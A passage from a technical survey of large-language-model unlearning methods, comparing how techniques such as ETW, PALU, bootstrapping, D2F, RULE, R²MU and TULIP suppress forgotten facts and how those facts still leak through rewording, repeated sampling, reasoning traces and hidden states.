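On the 10% split of TOFU, Wu and Zhou added this selection to four unlearning methods in three models. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short opening to complete the rest of an answer correctly. In all twelve combinations, selecting the top 20% lowered extraction strength for forgotten answers and raised it for retained ones. With NPO on Llama 2 7B, extraction strength fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for forgotten answers and rose from 0.47 to 0.66 for retained ones. The gains on WMDP were smaller. With NPO on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 32.8% on the biosecurity questions and rose from 54.8% to 56.9% on MMLU.

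The rule can go wrong when an answer repeats words from the question. For example, the question might be "Where was Mara Velin born?" and the answer "Mara Velin was born in Lisbon". Masking the name in the question might lower the probability of "Mara" at the start of the answer from 95% to 0.1%, a score of 6.9. But Wu and Zhou's default masking covers only the question, so the model can still see the name in the answer when it reaches "Lisbon". The probability of "Lisbon" might then fall only from 82.6% to 75%, a score of 0.1. The rule would select the author's name and could leave out her birthplace. The entropy term can add at most 0.3 to the combined score for "Lisbon", while "Mara" already has 0.7.

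If the answer were "She was born in Lisbon", masking would work much better, because the name would appear nowhere else. Wu and Zhou also mention that masking nouns is less precise when a text refers to its subject through pronouns or by implication.

### Entropy-guided Token Weighting

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy alone. Their method, Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW), multiplies the gradient ascent loss at each position by

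$$\omega_i = \frac{n H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

where $n$ is the length of the answer. The weights add up to $n$, so the method redistributes the pressure among the tokens without changing the total. It assumes that a model is confident about grammar and less certain about facts. This is nearly the opposite of CALIBURN's approach, which puts the most pressure on confident predictions.

Entropy depends on how probability is spread across all tokens, not just on the probability of the correct one. If the correct token, "Lisbon", has 50% and "Porto" has the other 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If a thousand cities share the other 50% equally, it is 4.15 nats.

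Koh and colleagues tested several rules against existing labels for the important words in TOFU. They measured each rule's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen informative token above a randomly chosen structural one; guessing would score 0.5. Ranking tokens from least to most probable, which is also how Hu and colleagues choose positions in SHRED, scored 0.66. ETW beat every other rule by at least 0.06. Rules that select all nouns or named entities often picked words repeated from the question, such as "author" or the author's name.

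On the 10% split of TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, ETW reached a forget quality of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for NPO, and lost 3.5% of general utility, compared with 6.6% for NPO. The average probability of the informative tokens fell from 0.957 to 0.415, the same as in the retrained model. But with Llama 2 7B, ETW's forget quality was only 0.01, while NPO's was 0.47. On WMDP, selecting only named entities worked as well as ETW on biosecurity and slightly better on cybersecurity.

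ETW's assumption fails for facts that a model knows very well, as the Harry Potter table shows. "Snape" had a probability of 99.75% before unlearning. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the entropy at that position can't have been more than 0.05, however the remaining 0.25% was distributed. Yang and colleagues also measured the ordinary word "a", which had a probability of 30.5%, so the entropy there was at least 0.61. ETW would therefore put at least 13 times as much weight on "a" as on "Snape". Koh and colleagues can change this ratio by adjusting the temperature used to compute the entropy. SHRED's rule would also choose "a" before "Snape".

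How a word is split into tokens also affects entropy. In an answer about an author whose parents were a waitress and an optometrist, ETW put the most weight on "Wait" and "Opt". This makes sense because "Opt" determines the profession, after which the rest of "Optometrist" is easy to predict, but it means that ETW gives little weight to the later pieces of a word.

### PALU

PALU, the method in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, deliberately leaves later pieces alone. It is based on the premise that if a model can't begin a sensitive phrase, it won't write the rest. It treats the tokens of an answer in three ways:

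1. A language model labels the sensitive phrases, and people check the labels and correct mistakes. The first three tokens of each phrase receive the forget loss.
2. Training keeps the predictions for ordinary tokens close to those of the original model.
3. The remaining tokens of each sensitive phrase receive no loss.

At the selected positions, PALU flattens the logits of the $K$ tokens that the original model ranked highest:

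$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2$$

By default, $K = 5{,}000$ and $c$ is the average of all the current model's logits. Flattening several candidates prevents the probability of "Lisbon" from moving to a close alternative. With $K = 1$, general utility fell to about 0.0001.

The choice of $c$ can make a token outside the flattened group the most likely one. Suppose $K = 3$ in the five-token example, so that PALU flattens "Lisbon", "Porto" and "the". If the other two logits don't change, the loss reaches zero when all three selected logits equal the average of the other two, which is 1.5. Each of the three then has a probability of 19%, while "Madrid", the first token outside the group, has 31%. In a real vocabulary, the 5,001st token would normally also have an above-average logit, so a fully trained model could give the highest probability to words that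 were unlikely under the original model. This may be why PALU produced phrases such as "a everybody's friend" when asked about the occupation of an author's father.

PALU still performed well overall. On the 5% split of TOFU, it reached a forget quality of 0.71 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.63 for NPO, and its general utility nearly matched the retrained model's. The method from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, which suppresses whole sensitive phrases, also scored 0.63 and sometimes produced garbled text at the suppressed positions, such as "The author's full name isitmap Bradley". On the news articles in MUSE, PALU lowered the score on forgotten material from 0.64 to 0.44, but this remained well above the retrained model's 0.33.

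PALU can miss the important word in a long phrase. If the labelled phrase is "the oldest quarter of Lisbon", the first three tokens are "the oldest quarter", so "Lisbon" receives no loss. The model could still write "a small street in Lisbon".

### Does blocking the start block the rest?

The experiments only partly support PALU's premise that blocking the beginning of a sensitive phrase is enough. With Llama 2 7B, training on the first three tokens gave a forget quality of 0.71, compared with 0.11 for three random tokens and 0.63 for all tokens, so position clearly matters. But with Llama 2 13B, forget quality rose from 0.25 with one token to 0.50 with three, and was 0.58 both with five and with all tokens. TOFU is also a weak test of the premise, because most of its sensitive phrases are only two to six tokens long, so three tokens often cover half of a phrase or more.

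The argument for the premise comes from how a model generates text. If $a$ is the blocked opening of a phrase and $b$ is the rest, then

$$p(a, b \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\; p(b \mid x, a)$$

Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.1% and leaves the second at 99%. The model will then write the phrase about once in a thousand answers. But if a user puts $a$ in the prompt, the first factor no longer matters and the model completes the phrase 99% of the time.

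Later pieces can survive in this way under other methods. In the Harry Potter table, the probability of "erva" following "Min" was still almost 100% after NPO and 70% after CALIBURN.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* doesn't test prompts that supply the start of a sensitive phrase. The closest evidence is its exact memorisation score, the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly given the correct preceding tokens. On the 5% split with Llama 2 7B, this share fell from 99.9% to 59.4%, compared with 66.7% for the retrained model, so supplying the right words didn't restore the whole answer. But the score averages over all positions, including ordinary words, so it doesn't measure how often the model completed a name from its beginning.

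A model can also produce the same token after a different prefix. One TOFU answer names Nicholas Sparks and Nora Roberts as the influences on the author Aysha Al-Hashim. After unlearning with PALU, the model answered "Barbara Cartland and Nicholas". PALU had flattened the prediction at the start of the list, where "Nicholas" appears in the training answer, but the model now produced it after "Barbara Cartland and", a prefix that answer doesn't contain.

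Rewording can have a similar effect on methods that weight tokens by probability. Yang and colleagues tested one called SatImp, which gives more weight to tokens with fairly high probabilities, on the 1% split of TOFU. It lowered extraction strength from 0.57 to 0.08 on the original answers, but on reworded answers extraction strength barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20. This difference between original and reworded answers didn't appear on the larger splits.

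Even a capital letter can matter, because "Challenger" and "challenger" are different tokens. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) asked ten harmless questions containing the word to models that had unlearned the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. One model gave plausible-looking answers only when the word was in lower case, and even those were often wrong.

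## How the forgotten meaning survives in the generated text

A model trained not to write "Mara Velin was born in Lisbon" may still write "She comes from Lisbon". Rewordings like this are common after unlearning, and the usual scores often miss them. The same fact can also appear in an answer to an indirect question, in one sample out of many, or in the reasoning some models write before answering.

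### The squeezing effect

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can score well without having forgotten properly. Both examples come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU.

The first is collapse. When asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents after gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "always". The probability of the original answer and the word overlap with it were both 0.00, which is a perfect score for forgetting on these measures.

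The meaning can also survive through rewording. The original model wrote that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, it wrote "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06. Word overlap had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, because the new sentence shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the old one. Li and colleagues call it spurious unlearning when the scores fall but the meaning remains. In another case, the NPO model gave the exact title of a book it had been trained to forget, *The Village That Vanished*, though its answer had a word overlap of only 0.36.

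They attribute the second failure to the squeezing effect, a term from research on fine-tuning. When training makes one answer less likely, softmax shifts the lost probability to other answers, and those that were already likely gain the most. At a single position, the likely alternative to "Lisbon" was the false "Porto", but the likely alternatives to a whole answer are often true. In the next table, which uses invented probabilities for answers to "Where was Mara Velin born?", only the first answer is removed.

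| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Velin was born in Lisbon | 60% | 0% |
| She was born in Lisbon | 20% | 50% |
| Lisbon | 10% | 25% |
| She was born in Porto | 5% | 12.5% |
| Other answers that don't reveal Lisbon | 5% | 12.5% |

The model no longer gives the exact answer in the forget set, but it still names Lisbon in 75% of its answers, down from 90%. Real training would lower this share somewhat further, because the model uses the same weights to produce the original answer and its rewordings, so the rewordings usually lose some probability too.

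To test whether likely alternatives keep the meaning, Li and colleagues collected varied answers from the original model with beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. They sorted the answers by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the original answer. The most likely answers were the closest. Answers from the NPO model scored only slightly below the top 20%, and well above those of a retrained model.

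Early in training, the top band became more likely as the target answer became less likely, under both gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so much that the top band lost probability too, while NPO kept the band's probability high.

As printed, the judge's instructions give a score of 5 both to identical meaning and to successful unlearning, which are opposites. The order of the three bands suggests that Gemini used the first definition, but the contradiction makes the ratings that compare unlearning methods harder to trust.

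### Suppressing the model's own answers

Li and colleagues' remedy is to lower the probability of the likely alternatives as well. Their first version, bootstrapping-token (BS-T), works at each position. If $e_y$ is the one-hot vector for the token in the forget set, and $q$ is the model's current distribution restricted to its $k$ most likely tokens and rescaled, the tokens to suppress have the weights

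$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda q$$

and training minimises $\sum_v t_v \log p_v$. With $\lambda = 0$, this is gradient ascent. The aim resembles that of SHRED, which removes a whole group of likely tokens to prevent paraphrases.

However, the printed formula does much less than this. Let $P$ be the combined probability of the top $k$ tokens. For any of them other than the target, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the logit by

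$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P}\right)$$

Li and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$ for an 8-billion-parameter model. The ten most likely tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, so $P$ is close to 1. The logit of "Porto" would then still rise and the logit of "Lisbon" would still fall, both at about 80% of their speed under gradient ascent, which makes BS-T almost the same as gradient ascent with smaller steps. Yet in their experiments the likely alternatives became steadily less probable, so something other than this formula must have contributed. They mention that a developer can smooth $q$ with a temperature, which would shift some of the pressure onto less likely tokens.

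The second version, bootstrapping-sequence (BS-S), has the model write several complete answers to each question in the forget set, adds them to that set, and trains against the expanded set. For Mara Velin, the additions would probably include "She was born in Lisbon". As described, BS-S doesn't check whether an answer contains the fact, so it also suppresses false and harmless answers.

The table shows results on TOFU for Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, and the three unlearning methods include a retain term.

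| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| BS-T | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

BS-S outperforms NPO on every split, though only slightly on the largest. The forgetting score includes the truth ratio, one of the measures that Li and colleagues criticise for missing rewordings, so these figures are only indirect evidence that BS-S prevents rewordings.

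On WMDP, BS-S lowered accuracy from 64% to 26% on the biosecurity questions and from 58% to 54% on general knowledge. NPO lowered biosecurity accuracy to 27% but reduced general knowledge to 44%. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method introduced with WMDP, did about as well as BS-S, with 29% and 55%. RMU pushes hidden states, instead of logits, towards a random vector when the model processes text from the forget set. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, both bootstrapping methods reduced recall of the books to zero, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.69 to 0.39.

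The new answers can also be false or incoherent. When asked again about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model generated the false answer that she writes in "the Taiwanese dialect". The BS-S model generated a long sentence that broke down into phrases such as "hers-been translation agony".

BS-T takes only slightly longer to train than simpler methods. BS-S is slower because the model has to write extra answers, and it uses more memory as the number of answers grows. With more than five extra answers per question, training no longer fit on an 80 GB GPU.

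### Aliases and paraphrases

Adding more answers to the forget set helps only with wordings similar to those answers. A fact can also survive under an alias, such as "the Portuguese capital", or through several clues in a longer explanation. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, therefore argue that unlearning should remove the fact itself, not selected tokens or the whole answer.

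Their method, D2F, treats an answer as a combination of sensitive meaning, other meaning and style. It counts an attribute as sensitive only if the answer introduces it, so anything already in the question is exempt. D2F prepares each example in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into a list of simple facts.
2. A verifier, which can itself be a language model, identifies the smallest set of facts that has to go before the answer stops revealing the sensitive attribute.
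3. D2F deletes those facts from the list.
4. A model writes a new answer from the remaining facts in the style of the original.

If the answer is "Mara Velin, who writes crime novels, was born in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal", D2F would delete both facts about her birthplace and keep the one about crime novels. Formally, if $A$ is the answer, $F^*$ the set to delete, and $V = 1$ means that nothing sensitive remains, then

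$$V(A \setminus F^*) = 1, \qquad V\big(A \setminus (F^* \setminus \{f\})\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } f \in F^*$$

The second condition prevents unnecessary deletions, because putting back any deleted fact would reveal the attribute again.

This rule can leave part of a secret in place. Suppose one answer mentions that Mara Velin was born in Portugal and that her birthplace is a capital city. These facts reveal Lisbon only when combined, so deleting either one is enough to pass the verifier. If D2F deletes the country, a user who learns it from another answer can still work out the city.

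Training then raises the probability of the new answer $A^+$ relative to the original, $A^-$. With $Q$ for the question, $M$ for the full list of facts and $\tilde M$ for the edited one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(A^+ \mid Q, \tilde M) - \log p(A^- \mid Q, M)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Masks on the two answers emphasise the sensitive words and their replacements, and further terms preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set. As printed, the loss gives the model a list of facts along with the question. A user's question comes without such a list, so the preference has to carry over to a different kind of prompt.

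On the 10% split of TOFU, Cong and colleagues report a knowledge forget rate of 0.89 for D2F. Word overlap on retained answers was 0.83, compared with 0.55 for direct preference optimization and 0.47 for ReLearn, a method that trains on invented alternative facts. This test used the same questions as training. A second test used held-out privacy questions from the KnowUnDo dataset, so it is better evidence that forgetting extends beyond the training examples. D2F's forget rate there was 0.92, compared with 0.70 and 0.82 for the other two methods.

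Preparing the data takes two calls to an outside language model for each forgotten example, and the first call includes the sensitive answer. A developer responding to a deletion request would therefore have to run that model privately or send the data to another company.

### Indirect questions

A question can also avoid the name that training associated with the fact. To test for this, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE, a set of training and test questions about four real subjects: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each subject has 25 facts to forget, and SUITE asks about each fact in three ways:

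- A direct question names the subject, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the subject, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question leaves out the name and requires an extra step of reasoning, as in "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?"

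Every question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all of them.

The table shows the share of *Challenger* facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model still revealed. The first four columns of figures show results after training on direct questions alone. The last column shows results after training on SUITE's training set, which adds reverse questions and a more varied retain set but contains no indirect questions. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

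| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type | Any type, after SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 0% |

On direct questions alone, RMU seems to have removed almost everything, but adding the indirect questions raises the share of revealed facts from 4% to 80%. NPO fails mainly on reverse questions, probably because training on direct questions lowers the logit of "73" after a prompt that names *Challenger* but never targets the token "Challenger", which is the answer to the reverse question.

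Reverse questions may exaggerate how much a model remembers. Someone who has forgotten the figure of 73 seconds could still name the shuttle that broke apart after liftoff. A model also gets 15 attempts per question and needs only one success. Indirect questions are a stricter test because the answer has to contain the forgotten fact.

SUITE's training set greatly reduced the failures of every method in the table except RMU. For NPO, the share of facts revealed by direct or indirect questions fell from 28% to 12%, even though the training set had no indirect questions. This suggests that varied training questions help a model forget under wordings it hasn't seen. But NPO's accuracy on the retained questions was only 40%, compared with 51% for the original model and 49% for JensUn. With 25 facts, each one accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

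Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports a similar gap from a controlled study, in which a model could appear on standard tests to have forgotten information that could still be recovered.

### Repeated sampling

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Suppose that, after unlearning, "Porto" has a probability of 60% and the forgotten answer, "Lisbon", still has 5%. A greedy test would never produce "Lisbon", but a chatbot that samples from the same distribution would produce it in about one answer out of 20.

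Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the risk for a user who asks the same question $k$ times. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer sample $j$ reveals, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Suppose a sample scores 1 if it leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and each sample leaks independently with probability $s$. The expected score of the most revealing of $k$ samples is then $1 - (1-s)^k$, which is the chance that at least one leaks. At 5% per sample, that chance is 40% in ten samples and 99.9% in 128.

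To estimate this without repeating the whole experiment many times, Reisizadeh and colleagues generate $n = 200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the 200 include no leak. With two leaks in 200 answers, the estimated chance of at least one leak is already 54% for $k = 64$.

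Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once sampling picks the first token of a sensitive phrase, the model tends to complete the phrase. This is the same risk already described for PALU.

They tested several methods on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the forgotten one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
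| Original model | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| RULE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The retrained model never saw these facts, yet it reached 0.62. Some TOFU answers are easy to guess in 128 attempts, and the judging model may also accept answers that are only roughly right. A rising curve alone is therefore weak evidence of memory. NPO's excess over the retrained model, 0.13 after rounding, is better evidence. The entropy penalty, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* proposed to protect against repeated questions, did slightly worse here than plain NPO.

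On WMDP, a model altered with NPO leaked nothing in free-form answers, but only because it wrote gibberish.

The amount of leakage depends on the sampling settings, especially top-p. A top-p of 0.2 restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability is at least 20%, often just one token. With this limit, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with $k$ even at a temperature of 1, whereas without it, leakage grew even at a temperature of 0.2. A low top-p, like an output filter, offers no protection once someone has the weights.

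RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' remedy, resembles BS-S but selects the answers it suppresses. After some ordinary unlearning, it repeats three steps:

1. The current model generates many answers to each forgotten question.
2. A scoring method picks out the answers that still leak.
3. Training lowers the probability of those answers along with the original ones.

RULE applies the same filtering to retained questions and adds good answers to the retain set. On TOFU, its retained score was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for the original model. Its leak@128 was 0.04, far below the retrained model's 0.62, so RULE must also be suppressing correct guesses that a model without the data would make. RULE was less thorough on the news articles in MUSE, where its leak@16 was 0.50, compared with 0.54 for BLUR-NPO and 0.77 for NPO.

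### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then had another model, o3-mini, sort the traces into four categories:

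- C1: irrelevant content
- C2: additional knowledge relevant to the question
- C3: correct elimination of at least one wrong option
- C4: support for the correct option

They count the last three as leaks. After RMU, 19.7% of the traces still leaked, down from 72.5%. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure was 31.2%.

Simple ways of discouraging the reasoning barely helped. Starting every response with an empty trace left 18.9% of the smaller model's traces leaking, and penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a new step, left 19.6% leaking. Wang and colleagues found that in subjects like biology the empty trace didn't reliably stop the model from reasoning.

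Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU to the traces. It divides each forget text into segments and has the model write a trace $r_i$ for each. If $h(r_i)$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $u$ a random vector and $c$ a scaling factor, the additional loss is

$$L_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h(r_i) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

Another term keeps the hidden states on worked mathematics problems close to their original values. R²MU reduced the share of leaking traces to 1.0% in the smaller model and 0.0% in the larger one, with about the same answer accuracy as RMU. The smaller model's average score on three reasoning tests was 52.6%, compared with 52.7% before unlearning. Without the mathematics term, it fell to zero. The general knowledge score fell from 53.0% to 46.4%, about as much as with RMU. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether attacks or further training would bring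 the leaks back.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested a measure that can seem to show that a model's weights still hold forgotten content. The measure is the rate at which the content appears in reasoning traces minus the rate at which it appears in final answers. A positive gap is usually taken to mean that unlearning has suppressed the content in the answers without removing it from the weights.

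One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on biographies of 60 invented authors. Each biography included a canary, a distinctive phrase easy to search for in the output. The model learned to restate the biography in its reasoning trace before answering. The study then applied negative preference optimization (NPO) to the answers only, so the unlearning loss never directly targeted the restatement. Each test prompt supplied the first six tokens of a canary.

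After unlearning, the full canary appeared in 60% of the answers and 83% of the traces. Li, Fan and Zhuang then replaced the trace with a short opening that didn't contain the canary and left the weights unchanged. The canary rate in answers fell to 37%, and to 20% with an empty trace. The rate therefore depended heavily on the text before the answer as well as on the weights.

The effect was also unstable. In a second run with a different random seed, the gap was 18 points, but replacing the trace raised the canary rate in answers to between 98% and 100%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was −92 points. NPO hadn't reduced the canary rate in that model's answers. More than half of the model's responses lacked the marker that closes the trace, so the scoring program counted the whole of those responses as the answer.

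Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that a positive gap neither proves nor rules out memory in the weights. When they supplied the correct preceding tokens, the Qwen model's top prediction still matched the canary at 90% or more of positions. They don't treat this as proof of memory either, because they ran no comparison with mismatched openings or other authors.

Their criticism applies to the subtraction, not to Wang and colleagues' count of leaking traces. A trace that supports the correct answer to a hazardous question helps anyone who can read it, regardless of why the model wrote it. Li, Fan and Zhuang recommend repeating the test with a replacement trace and checking whether the result changes before drawing conclusions about the weights.

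## How the forgotten fact survives inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's text alone whether its weights still hold a fact, so they also examine the hidden states that produce the text. A model often computes its answer several layers before the last one, and unlearning can hide that answer by changing only the later layers. But finding a trace of a fact in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model can still use that fact.

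### How an answer forms

Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to the hidden state it receives. The hidden states at all layers therefore have the same length, and a researcher can multiply any of them by the output matrix to see which token it already favours. This technique is the logit lens. At layer $\ell$, it gives token $v$ the logit

$$z_v^{(\ell)} = w_v \cdot \phi(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation step, and $w_v$ is the output vector of token $v$, meaning its row in the output matrix when the matrix has one row per token. After "Mara Velin was born in", the lens might show "Lisbon" as the top token at layer 14 of a 32-layer model, "Porto" at layer 15, and "Lisbon" again from layer 20 to the end.

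The lens can't show whether later layers use the information it detects. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TULIP* by moving hidden states from one model to another. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU and a second copy, the oracle, on TOFU without the authors in the 5% forget split. For each token of the forgotten answers, they ran the oracle on the preceding text and replaced only the last position's hidden state at one layer with the first model's. The oracle's remaining layers then finished the computation.

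On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, which is plausible because many are ordinary words. With the transplanted state, it predicted all of them. The oracle's weights had never held these facts, so the facts must have come from the single transplanted vector.

Transplants worked at intermediate layers, and the layer where they began to work varied widely from token to token. This is more informative than success at the very last layer, which would be almost automatic because hardly any computation remains. Kim and colleagues call the computation before the transplant begins to work formation and the computation after it readout. They place the boundary at the earliest layer where a transplant succeeds and keeps succeeding at every later layer.

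### Changing only the last step

A loss on the final logits falls equally whether training disrupts formation or readout. If $R$ is the final hidden state, $W$ the output matrix and $b$ a list of constants with one entry per token, the logits are

$$z = WR + b$$

Lowering the entry for "Lisbon" in $b$ would suppress the word after every prefix and leave $R$ unchanged. The last layers can do the same thing more selectively, because the hidden state they receive also carries information about whom the sentence describes.

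Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that hide facts in this way. He generated 156 fictional people, each born in one of 12 cities, and taught two small models the birthplaces of 108 of them. He then applied NPO with a retain term to make the models forget 48 people, but froze the lower layers. In one run on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, only the last layer and the final normalisation could change. Accuracy on the forgotten birthplaces still fell from 100% to 14.6%, not far above the 8.3% expected from guessing, while accuracy on retained people was 98.3%. The hidden states below the last layer were identical to the original model's for every input.

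Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make the argument mathematically. They consider a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states for which $Wv$ is almost the same number for every token. Moving the hidden state along $v$ then adds almost the same amount to every logit, which softmax cancels out. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation from a constant, their theorem states that

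$$I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $S$ is the secret, $Z$ is the next token and $C$ is the preceding text. $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given secret, $N$ measures how widely that average varies between secrets, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of random noise along $v$. The second bound shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but the first doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The hidden state can therefore reveal a great deal about the secret even when the output reveals nothing.

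The proof requires noise in the hidden state that is independent of the text so far. In an ordinary transformer, the text completely determines the hidden state, so the theorem is better read as an illustration. It also shows only that such a gap can exist, not whether training produces one.

The outcome depends partly on which weights can change. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them, which makes it far simpler than a language model. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, and measured how well B could still be detected using the AUROC (also called the AUC), where guessing scores 0.5.

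When the compressing weights were frozen, suppression lowered the AUROC to 0.504, but restoring one constant in the output step raised it to 0.820. When those weights trained at the same rate as the rest, the AUROC after the same repair was only 0.501. The score of a simple classifier reading the hidden state also fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible classifiers still detected some information. Training the network on its other outputs caused part of this loss, because it weakened B even without a penalty on B's output.

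### Output vectors that many contexts share

Suppressing a token can also damage retained knowledge, because many contexts depend on the same output vector. *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as *TULIP*, reports that hidden states leading to the same token differ only in directions perpendicular to that token's output vector. The paper calls the set of these states the same-output plane.

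Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the output vector for "Lisbon" is (2, 0). The logit for "Lisbon" is then twice the hidden state's first number, and the second number has no effect.

| Prefix | Hidden state | Original logit of "Lisbon" | With the output vector halved | With only the first state moved to (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Velin was born in | (3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
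| The capital of Portugal is | (3, −2) | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The two hidden states differ only in the second number, so they lie in the same plane. Shrinking the output vector suppresses "Lisbon" in both sentences, although only the first contains private information. Changes to earlier layers can have similar side effects. Kim and colleagues found that how a token's logit builds up across layers depends more on the token than on the question, so the logit for "Lisbon" builds up in much the same way in the forgotten and retained sentences.

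Their remedy, Break the Output Geometry (BOG), moves the hidden state of the forgotten input along the token's output vector, as in the last column, and is meant to leave the plane intact for other inputs. The model's statistics for other tokens determine how far it moves the state. They report that BOG balances forgetting and retention better than other methods on TOFU.

In the example, the forgotten sentence's second number stays at 1 after the move. If that number carries information about Mara Velin's birthplace, a suitable decoder could still recover the birthplace from it. Moving a state along one direction is mainly a way to limit damage to other sentences, and more thorough erasure can damage other information. Samanta and colleagues tested a case in which two features, A and B, used opposite directions in the hidden state. Erasing B's direction also erased A's and raised the error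 on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

### Changing the layer where the token forms

TULIP, the method that Kim and colleagues built on their transplant experiment, is designed to disrupt formation without affecting readout. Finding the exact boundary requires the oracle, which a developer doesn't have, so TULIP uses the logit lens to estimate it as the earliest layer from which the target token ranks first through the final layer. In the Mara Velin example, this is layer 20. Layer 14 doesn't count because "Porto" overtakes "Lisbon" at layer 15.

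At the estimated boundary, training minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \left(\frac{\phi(h)\cdot w_t}{\lVert\phi(h)\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2$$

which is the squared cosine of the angle between the normalised hidden state and the target's output vector. The loss reaches zero when the two are perpendicular, and at that point the logit lens gives the target a logit of zero. If the final logit of "Lisbon" also fell to zero and the other four stayed the same, its probability would be 1.2%.

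The loss applies at the boundary between formation and readout, so it changes only the layers up to that boundary. But the same layer may be part of formation for one token and readout for another, so TULIP includes a retain term that keeps the hidden states at every layer close to their original values on the retain set.

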